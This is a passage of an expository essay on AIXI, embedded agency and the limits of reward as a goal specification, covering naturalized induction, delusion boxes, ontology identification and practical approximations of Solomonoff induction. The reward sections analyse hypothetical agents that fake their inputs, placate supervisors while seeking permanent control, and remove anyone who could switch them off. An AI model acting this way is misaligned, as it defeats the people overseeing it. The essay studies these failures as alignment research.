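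AIXI connects its hypotheses to its experience by a single fixed rule, that a program's output is what the agent perceives. Bensinger sketches an alternative in which the agent considers "bridge hypotheses", guesses about which physical events in a universe correspond to which experiences, and looks for a simple universe together with a simple bridge. The agent could learn from other people's injuries, because a bridge that connects brains to experiences might also apply to its own hardware. Bensinger admits that this is still informal. Until someone specifies how to measure the simplicity of a bridge, we can't use the proposal to work out how confident the agent should be that an anvil would hurt it.

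### An agent made of bits in the environment

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) puts the agent inside the environment in two stages. In the first, called space embedding, the agent's program and memory are in the environment, but a separate, unlimited computer still runs the program. At each step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines what that program will actually be. The environment might leave the proposal unchanged, damage it, or replace it with an upgrade written by the agent's owners. Unlike AIXI and AIXItl, the agent can in principle predict these outcomes.

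In the dualistic model, an environment can base rewards only on an agent's actions. An environment that can read the agent's program can also base rewards on the program itself. For any agent, there is then an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

In the second stage, space-time embedding, the separate computer disappears and the environment runs the agent's program. Let π_1 be the bits that the programmers put into the environment at the start, and let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the environment at step t. The value of a history is

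V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) × [ γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t) ].

Here ρ gives the probability of what comes next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value among all programs up to a chosen length. This equation takes a maximum only once, over the initial program, whereas AIXI's takes one in every cycle. After that initial choice, physics determines what happens.

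Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells like the Game of Life. The programmers can fill a small square of cells however they like. A certain pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 for every step on which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. Suppose a bare heart would last 100 steps on average, a heart behind a wall 1,000, and a heart surrounded by machinery that detects gliders and moves out of their way 10,000. If these are the only three designs and all steps count equally, the last one is best. That design doesn't need to contain a representation of its goal. After the first step the agent may drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings, and the definition doesn't depend on where the agent's boundary is.

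This framework can express the Heating Up game, because the agent's calculations are events in the environment and can have any effects that physics allows. It also needs no separate limit on computing time, since the environment determines how fast the agent runs.

Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's equation explains little about naturalized induction, because someone has to supply a distribution ρ that already expresses our beliefs about the environment. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal distribution adjusted to include everything we know. But Soares was asking for a universal distribution over environments that contain the agent, and the equation leaves the environments, the score and the weights unspecified.

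It also leaves open how an agent can compare actions when it will take only one of them, which is what *Embedded Agency* presents as confusing about Emmy's situation. The programmers use the equation to compare initial programs from outside, before the agent exists. Like Alexei, they have a function that returns the result of each choice they could make. But the programmers are part of the environment too, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge, so a complete account would also have to explain their choice.

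Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. Their criticism is fair, because one can prove little about an arbitrary pattern of bits in an arbitrary environment. AIXI's assumptions are false of real agents, but they made it possible to prove that its predictions converge.

One can learn more by adding assumptions, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares did in a study announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). They used a version of the framework based on formal logic, in which the agent treats its own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. Suppose the agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. If it trusts its future reasoning without restriction, it can conclude every day that a later version will press the button, and so never press it. If it instead requires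 a proof that its successor's reasoning is sound, it may be unable to approve even an obviously harmless change to its program, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness.

### Which computations does a universe run?

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she presented as a formal theory of naturalized induction. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter consider Kosoy's theory one of the more extreme departures from AIXI and leave it out of their analysis.

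A hypothesis in the new theory covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, and the theory derives from it which programs the world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if a different output from the program would have required a different physical state. A pocket calculator that displays 9 is running the sum 4 + 5, because it would have displayed 8 if the sum had come to 8. A rock would have been the same either way, so it is not running the sum, even if someone devises a way to read its vibrations as the calculation. This gives an exact meaning to the claim that a universe embeds an algorithm, which Soares's first question requires.

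The agent needs no special input or output channel. It considers what the world would be like if its own program followed a given policy everywhere the world runs that program, including in any copies. It is as impossible for the agent to take a note it provably leaves behind as for 4 + 5 to equal 8. But a hypothesis can leave a program's output open, so the theory can work with suppositions like these without first proving them false.

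This treatment restricts what the agent can want. Its utility depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, and the theory works only if running an additional program never lowers that utility. The agent can value a simulation of a happy life, and it can be indifferent to a simulation of a life of torture, but it cannot prefer that nobody run the torture simulation. Many people would want a powerful agent to have that preference, so the restriction is a serious objection to the theory as it stands, even if its account of embedding is right.

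## Is maximizing reward the right statement of a goal?

AIXI's possible goals are even more restricted than those of Kosoy's agent, because they can depend on only one part of its percepts, the reward. Soares argues that most goals cannot be put in this form. People care about what happens in the world, whereas a reward is only a signal that the agent receives.

### A photograph of smiling faces

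Suppose an agent sees the world through a video camera, and its designers reward it whenever the picture contains smiling human faces, hoping that it will make people happy. Soares expects an agent with a high score on the Legg–Hutter measure to put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Real people sometimes frown or walk out of the picture, so making them happy might earn an average reward of 0.6 per step, while the photograph earns 1.

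The agent has worked out how its rewards arise and chosen the plan that brings the most, as AIXI's equation requires. An agent that understood this but kept telling jokes would score lower on the measure. The fault is therefore in the specification rather than in the agent, and a better approximation of AIXI would not correct it, because it would find the photograph sooner.

*From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as the rest of its environment. But its hypotheses about reward only predict the number it will receive, so it doesn't learn what its rewards are for. Suppose one program gives a reward when people nearby are happy, and another gives a reward when the camera's picture contains a smile. A bus with a smiling face in a toothpaste advertisement drives past a gloomy crowd, and the agent receives a reward of 1. This eliminates the first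 program, which predicted no reward. The designers would say that the first program described the goal correctly and the camera made a mistake, but AIXI has no way to treat a reward as mistaken.

Replacing the camera with a person who presses a button doesn't solve the problem. The person could punish the agent for trying to reach the button, which might restrain it for a while, but Soares expects that a sufficiently capable agent would placate its supervisors while it looked for a way to take permanent control. A sensor that is harder to fool has a similar weakness, because the agent will look for the easiest way to trigger it. The agent will achieve the intended goal only if no other way of getting the reward is easier, and designers cannot rule out tricks they have not thought of.

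According to the forum LessWrong (2020), Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Hutter himself co-wrote a paper with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne (2022) on how advanced agents might intervene in how they are rewarded.

The Legg–Hutter measure includes environments in which the reward always matches the number of happy people, and in those AIXI would do what its designers wanted. But nobody knows how to build such an environment, because a real reward has to come from a physical device, and a capable agent may be able to tamper with the device or with what it measures. Reward works well for a chess program whose whole world is the game, because the program can get the reward for a win only by winning.

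### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask whether agents with other goals would also falsify their inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent that can change everything the environment sends. At every step, the agent chooses both an action in the environment and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

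An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.6, that is about 71%.

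A second agent has a fixed goal instead of a reward. It receives a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has achieved the goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose three observations are enough to show success, but actually achieving the goal takes 20 steps. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, using the box has an expected utility of at least p/2³, compared with 1/2²⁰ for actually achieving the goal. The agent therefore uses the box even if p is only one in 100,000.

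A third agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same image forever. Both this agent and the one with a fixed goal have to replace what they see, so they stop observing the world. The reward maximizer only has to overwrite its reward, which is a single number, and can still observe everything else.

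Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended. It tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, weighted by their prior probability. The box would show the agent only what the agent had set it to show. All hypotheses that include the box predict those observations equally well, so the agent could not eliminate any of them. It learns more by observing the world directly.

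These are informal arguments rather than theorems, and the one about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems too hopeful. The agent avoids the box because it gains no information from observations it controls, but its goal gives it no reason to make anyone happy. It might not even learn anything useful. Each toss of a fair coin eliminates about half of its remaining hypotheses by weight, so it could keep watching coin tosses forever.

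Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's program. A reward maximizer with a delusion box already has the highest possible reward and can lose it only if something changes its program. In the simple case they analyse, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Such an agent could be harmful, because it has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off.

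### What can a reward express?

Many researchers nevertheless consider reward a good way to state goals. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can regard all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time.

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a different claim. It proposes that maximizing a reward in a rich enough world would produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually start a company.

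This may well be true, but if anything it supports Soares's argument. It explains how a simple reward could produce a very capable agent, but not how to make that agent do what people want. The paper also gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection". A robot with all the abilities in the paper might learn when the inspections happen and which cupboards the inspector never opens.

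The reward hypothesis is more relevant, and mathematicians can test parts of it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current situation and action cannot express some simple tasks. One is to walk across a grid in any direction without ever turning. Another has the same structure as the following example.

A robot visits the hall and the kitchen in turn, and in each room it follows a fixed rule for switching the lamp on or off. Its owner wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't care which. Let h be the extra reward for switching on the hall lamp, and k the extra reward for switching on the kitchen lamp.

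| Policy | Acceptable? | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps off | No | 0 |
| Hall lamp on | Yes | h |
| Kitchen lamp on | Yes | k |
| Both lamps on | No | h + k |

Both acceptable policies must get more reward than leaving the lamps off, so h and k must be positive. But then switching on both lamps gets the most reward, so no choice of h and k works.

In nearly every setting they tried, Abel and colleagues found some tasks that no reward could express. They generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, where each task was a set of acceptable policies. They also found an efficient way to construct a suitable reward for a task or show that none exists. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will be used.

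None of this is a direct problem for AIXI, because its environments can remember the past. A program could record what the robot did in the hall and then reward the right choice in the kitchen. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works in general. If preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a utility function on histories can represent them. The reward for each step can then be the resulting change in utility. For example, if a step raises the utility from 3 to 5, its reward is 2. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

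Bowling and colleagues also identify the extra condition under which a reward can ignore the past. In the version without discounting, if two histories are equally likely, the agent must not care which one has a given step added at the beginning. The lamp task violates this condition because the owner wants the step of switching on the hall lamp added to a history in which the kitchen lamp stays off.

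Other goals fail the basic conditions. Two sums of rewards can always be compared, but a person may be unable to rank justice against mercy and still not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore concludes that rewards cannot represent goals that involve such incomparable values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which rewards that ignore the past can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks that depend on what could happen as well as what does.

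These results establish whether there is a list of numbers that ranks histories correctly, but not whether the agent will keep receiving those numbers once it can influence the device that sends them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that depend on the agent's own observations from goals that depend on a designer's experiences, and they extend their theorem to the second kind. Soares could accept the theorem in both cases and still object that if the designer's experiences determine the reward, the agent has a reason to control those experiences.

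### Utility without a reward signal

One alternative is to include a utility function in the agent's definition, so that its goal no longer depends on an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, does this for AIXI by assigning a utility to each history of actions and percepts. They hope that letting users specify the utility function separately might help align AI systems with human aims.

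This generalization requires an extra choice, because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop after finitely many percepts. The standard sum of rewards treats such an end as death, since it counts only the rewards received until then. With a general utility function, designers have to decide how much an unfinished history is worth. They can keep treating the missing probability as the probability of death and assign a utility to the life that has ended. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the risk of death, so they also consider treating it as ignorance. The agent then knows only that something will follow, and judges each policy by its worst possible continuation.

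They describe an environment in which the choice of interpretation matters. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. But if it means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. The same agent with the same beliefs therefore prefers action 1 if the missing probability means death and action 2 if it means ignorance. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so both interpretations give the same values.

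The pessimistic interpretation has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the resulting values from below. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

With a utility function on histories, an agent has no button to seize, but it can still hold a photograph of smiling faces up to its camera. Its history contains the camera's pictures, and a utility function that counts smiles in them will count printed ones. Ring and Orseau's second agent had a utility function on histories, and it used the delusion box. The designers could give a low utility to every history in which the agent holds up a photograph, but they would have to recognize each trick from the agent's actions and percepts alone.

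The utility function therefore has to evaluate the world that produced the percepts, not just the percepts themselves. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which the agent applies to its model of the environment. Such an agent can predict that the photograph will make the camera record smiles while the people in its model remain unhappy, so it gains nothing by putting the photograph up. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, would have simpler and more serious problems anyway.

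That reply is fair as a point about predictive accuracy, but a model can predict every percept correctly without indicating which of its parts represent people.

### Counting diamonds inside a program

"Happy people" is hard to define, so Soares considers a goal that seems as objective as possible. An agent should produce diamond, and its score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, summed over time. A hypothesis in AIXI is a program together with a history of actions and percepts, so to evaluate a plan, the agent would have to find the carbon atoms inside the program.

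One program might store a list of atoms with their elements and positions. The agent could then easily count diamond by checking whether each carbon atom has exactly four carbon neighbours at the right distance. A second program might divide space into tiny cells and store how much matter of each kind every cell contains. A third might store the room as surfaces and colours and compute the camera's image from them, without representing atoms. All three could fit the agent's observations equally well.

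A counting rule written for the first program would be useless for the others. It might count no diamond in them whatever the agent did, or it might count some unrelated pattern in the program's memory as a huge amount of diamond. The second error could be worse, because an agent that maximizes expected diamond would give a lot of weight to a program that appeared to contain so much of it. The designers also couldn't write a separate rule for each program, since there are infinitely many and the agent may come to believe one that nobody has seen.

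Suppose the designers understood the agent's first model, which treated atoms as tiny balls, and wrote the correct rule for it. The agent then discovers that physics is quantum mechanical. Its new model describes a quantum state, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible arrangement of particles. This model has no list of balls with definite positions, so the old rule has nothing to count. Diamonds still exist, so something in the new model must correspond roughly to carbon atoms, but the correspondence has unclear cases. For example, someone has to decide how far a bond can stretch before it stops counting as a bond, and how much diamond there is when the state combines an arrangement that contains a diamond with one that doesn't.

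A model's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. Soares uses "ontology identification" to mean the problem of finding, in a model of reality, the things that a goal refers to. Rewards avoid this problem because a reward of 1 is the same number in every program. Any replacement for AIXI's definition that refers to the world loses this advantage.

### Translating a goal into a new model

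de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a partial solution for an agent that replaces one model with another. His models have finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and that state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

The method looks for two translations, one from the new states to the old ones and one back. A translation can be uncertain, for example matching a new state to each of two old ones with probability 1/2. To test a pair of translations, one takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree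 about what the agent will observe. A program searches for the pair with the smallest total disagreement. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates to.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program started from random translations and made small improvements until it could find no more. In the best of ten runs, it matched the end squares and the squares next to them to their counterparts in the old corridor. It matched the middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about 1/2. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

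If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the second square of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of about 0.5. This is less obviously right, because no state in the original corridor had half the utility of the goal. The method finds states that behave alike, but it doesn't use the designers' reasons for caring about the second square. If they cared about it because it held a charger, the middle square might be worth nothing.

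De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. In 2015 Soares described this work as preliminary and the problem as open. Kosoy's later physicalism avoids part of the problem by defining goals in terms of which programs the world runs, since a program can remain the same when the underlying physics turns out to be different. This might suit goals about minds, if minds are programs, but it doesn't help an agent whose goal is to find diamonds.

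People face the same problem, and de Blanc suggests studying how they solve it. Jewellers did not have to change their trade when physicists stopped thinking of atoms as tiny balls, because every stone they sold as a diamond was still a diamond under the new theory. An agent that tries to produce as much diamond as possible cannot rely on familiar cases in this way, because it would also search through arrangements of matter that no jeweller has handled. Some of these would count as diamond only because of a flaw in how the goal was translated into the new theory, and the agent would choose them if they were easier to make.

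## Do the ideals tell us anything about systems that can be built?

Engineers might learn from AIXI's equation how to build a better learning system, even though it doesn't define diamonds or happy people, and Hutter thinks they can. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), which Hutter co-wrote, describes AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited. It compares AIXI with the minimax principle, which is to choose the option with the best worst case, as Shannon's perfect chess player does. According to the paper, such principles "can provide important theoretical guidance in the design of practical algorithms".

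Demski and Garrabrant claim less for AIXI. They value it as an example of what understanding an agent would be like and as a contrast with embedded agents. Neither use requires any practical system to resemble AIXI.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction offers designers much guidance. Every learning method that a computer can run has an inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions it starts with about its data, and it does badly where those assumptions are false. He thinks designers should study these assumptions instead of trying to approximate a universal method.

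### A small AIXI that plays Pacman

Veness and colleagues built an agent called MC-AIXI, which uses extended versions of existing algorithms in place of AIXI's average over all programs and search of every possible future.

For learning, the agent uses context tree weighting. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and the number of bits it uses depends on what they are. For example, it might predict a 1 with a probability of 90% whenever the last bit was a 1, but also use the bit before that whenever the last was a 0. The algorithm quickly computes the exact average of the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, giving smaller trees more weight. For planning, the agent simulates 500 possible futures with its model before each move, looking between 2 and 12 cycles ahead and concentrating on the actions that have done best in the simulations so far.

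The researchers tested the agent on nine small games, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and Pacman with a restricted view. In one game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, it gains about 6.7. The agent isn't given any of this information, so it has to learn that listening is informative and worth doing more than once.

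MC-AIXI did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every game used to compare them. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and U-Tree needed too much computation to run for long.

Two descriptions of this work overstate how closely it approximates the ideals. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the work, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved", and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call context tree weighting an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction. But the agent bases each prediction on at most the last 96 bits. In Pacman, where each cycle takes 26 bits, that covers fewer than four moves. Suppose a stream consists of runs of 1s, each one digit longer than the last, with a single 0 between them. A very short program prints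 this stream, and Solomonoff's predictor learns it. But once a run passes 96 digits, the last 96 bits are all 1s until the run ends, so a context tree of that depth can never learn when the next 0 is due.

The agent also explores differently from AIXI. It often cannot look far enough ahead to see what it would gain from trying an unfamiliar action, so its designers made it act at random during training. In Pacman it chooses almost every move at random at first, and the probability of a random move takes about 69,000 cycles to halve. The designers had to choose this schedule separately for each game, and they could not get it from AIXI's equation because AIXI never acts at random.

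Veness and colleagues argue that their agent can come close to the best possible average reward in environments that depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles and always allow recovery from mistakes. They admit that the argument is not completely rigorous for the agent they built. Even so, AIXI has no comparable guarantee for all computable environments. They obtained theirs by excluding most of those environments, which supports Sterkenburg's advice to think about assumptions.

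### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate the universal mixture itself by training neural networks to predict the output of random programs.

The method relies on the fact that Bayesian predictions minimize average log loss. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9, and half from a coin that does so with probability 0.1. After a single 1, Bayes's rule gives another 1 a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is also the prediction with the lowest average loss. A network that minimizes its loss on such sequences must therefore make the Bayesian prediction, although nobody has programmed Bayes's rule into it. If the sources are random programs for a universal machine, the Bayesian prediction is Solomonoff's.

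In practice the researchers had to cut the programs short, so they ran each one for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. The programs used a language with seven instructions. The researchers trained several types of network, each on about 64 million sequences.

Larger networks generally predicted better. Nobody can calculate how well Solomonoff's predictor would have done, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss. To calculate this limit, they took the program that had produced each sequence, removed its redundant instructions, and used the prior probability of what was left. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but that doesn't show that they came close to the ideal. The researchers call the limit loose, and the ideal predictor also benefits from every other program that prints the same sequence.

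A second experiment gives a clearer comparison. For data generated by random context trees, context tree weighting makes the best possible predictions. Large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, matched it when trained on such data. This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture. It doesn't show that a network can learn the universal mixture, because context trees are a small and simple class.

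The researchers also tested the networks trained on random programs using fifteen tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers' accuracy improved only slightly. Transformers trained on 256-symbol sequences from context trees or from the fifteen tasks also predicted poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols. Solomonoff's predictor has a single limit on its loss for an endless sequence, so an approximation that predicts poorly when the sequence becomes four times longer lacks an important part of the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

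Their choice of programs mattered too. By making some sequences of instructions more likely than others, they obtained 137 times as many programs with interesting output. They proved that the mixture remains universal after such a change, so the theory permits both ways of choosing programs but gives no reason to prefer the one that worked better.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training a model on the results of random computation, before its task is known, helps it learn later. The output of random programs may therefore be useful training data even if no network trained on it comes close to Solomonoff induction.

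### Language models as compressors

A computer that predicts data well can also store it in less space. Arithmetic coding uses a predictor's probabilities to encode a sequence in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

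These figures leave out the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the files. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Its compressed speech files are smaller than FLAC's by 13.9% of the original size, so it would have to compress about a terabyte of speech to make up for its own size. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, confirm that large models do worse than standard compressors when the size of their parameters is included. They trained smaller models on 165 gigabytes of text, images and sound to find some that could compete. Even small models could handle several kinds of data, but they generally did poorly on kinds missing from their training.

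A model's size counts only once, like the length of a program in Solomonoff's regret bound, so it matters less as the amount of data grows. But good compression doesn't reveal how the model achieves it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor should exploit visible statistical patterns, so a low loss doesn't establish that a network weights programs by their length.

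### Does Solomonoff induction explain deep learning?

A large neural network could fit its training examples in countless ways, many of which would fail on new examples. Researchers want to know why training so often finds one that works. Sterkenburg lists several recent papers that relate Solomonoff induction to this question, including papers by Goldblum and colleagues, Wilson, and Young and Witbrock. The title of Young and Witbrock's paper describes transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction.

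He examines a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues most closely. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. A network with random parameters was far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−C, where C is a measure of complexity based on how far the Lempel–Ziv algorithm can compress the function's table of outputs. Different ways of choosing the random parameters gave similar results. If functions that matter in the real world are also simple in this sense, the preference could help explain why networks generalize. Mingard and colleagues see a "qualitative similarity" with Solomonoff induction, which also considers all hypotheses and strongly prefers simple ones.

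Two methods can both prefer simplicity and disagree about what is simple. A Boolean function of twenty inputs has a table of about a million outputs. If these are the first million binary digits of π, a short program can print the table, so Solomonoff's prior gives it a high weight for a table of its length. Lempel–Ziv compression looks for repeated passages and would find almost none here. A neural network that prefers tables Lempel–Ziv compresses well would therefore treat this one much like a million coin flips.

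Sterkenburg adds that every predictor favors sequences that are simple by some measure, because its probabilities determine a code in which likely sequences have short descriptions. To explain why neural networks work, researchers therefore have to identify which kind of simplicity the networks favor and which kinds of data it suits. Mingard and colleagues have begun to do this, and the value of their result doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory.

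*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims a closer mathematical connection. Engineers often penalize a network for having large parameters. The paper argues that, as task complexity grows without limit, the network that best balances this penalty against its errors compresses the data almost as well, in proportion, as the best program could. Training may not find this network. This approach also selects a single explanation, whereas Solomonoff's predictor averages over all of them.

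*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, extends the argument about log loss to language models, which learn from text produced by a vast number of different sources. A model that minimized its loss perfectly would act as a Bayesian mixture of those sources. This would explain how a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The review suggests that such models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

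But such a mixture would cover only the sources in the training data. The review notes that if a task has no weight there, no prompt can make an ideal predictor of this kind settle on it. Real models also depart from Bayesian reasoning. For data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses, a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the next observation. In the example with two coins, the probability of a 1 would become 0.82 or 0.18 with equal chance, so it must be 0.5 now. According to the review, Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically break this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for perfectly trained models. This defends the theory against the finding, but it also means the theory alone cannot predict how a particular imperfect model will behave.

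### Is closer to the ideal better?

No computable approximation keeps Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable source, so a designer needs some other reason to believe that a closer approximation will perform better. Getting closer to the ideal in only one respect can make predictions worse. Suppose a computer can run 1,000 instructions before each prediction, and each hypothesis needs 500 instructions to produce one. The computer can run two hypotheses. If it instead divides its time equally among 1,000 hypotheses, each gets one instruction and none produces a prediction. The longer list is closer to Solomonoff's, which contains every program, but it helps only if the computer also becomes faster.

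*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor whose average loss is almost perfect can still fail badly in a particular environment. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of one in a billion, and someone changes the predictor so that after this string it gives each of the next million bits a probability of 1/2. This adds at most one bit of loss per step, and only when the string appears, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. But in an environment that always begins with this string, the changed predictor loses a million bits over those steps. If that environment has a weight of about one in a billion, the ideal predictor would lose only about 30 bits in total. Li and Teng prove that the possible extra loss grows in proportion to the gap in average loss divided by the environment's weight, and so exponentially with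 the environment's complexity.

They also prove a result that favours the defenders. If test environments occur as often as their weights in the training mixture imply, a gap of 0.001 bits raises the expected total of squared errors by less than 0.001. An imperfect predictor can therefore do very well on average and still fail in rare environments.

The average depends on the reference machine, though. For exact predictors, switching to a machine with an interpreter of c bits adds at most c bits of loss. For an approximate predictor tested with another machine's weights, Li and Teng's bound can multiply the effect of the gap by 4^c, or about a million if c is 10. They suggest protecting important but rare tasks by giving them a fixed share of the training data, so that the limit on the damage depends on that share instead of the tasks' original weight. This is sensible, but someone has to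 decide which tasks are important.

Defenders can answer that practical chess programs also gave up the guarantee of perfect play, but still improved as they searched more of the game tree. They can argue that Solomonoff's theory likewise supports using large models, varied data and training for compression, all of which current language models combine. The theory also inspired a prize that Hutter founded in 2006 for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. The prize in turn inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor.

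This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an ideal is useless unless its approximations share its guarantees, but it doesn't establish that designers need this particular ideal. The argument about log loss works for any collection of sources, including collections much smaller than the set of all programs. Sterkenburg accepts that the ideal may have motivated researchers, but thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and asks whether anyone needed so much mathematics for that. Chess programmers also had an agreed test for different ways of shortening the search, which was to see which program won more games. Designers of general learning systems must first choose which environments to test them in.

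Demski and Garrabrant's use of AIXI doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Their questions would remain open even if Veness and colleagues' agent had scored perfectly in all nine games, because the computer running the agent was outside the games and nothing in them could damage it.
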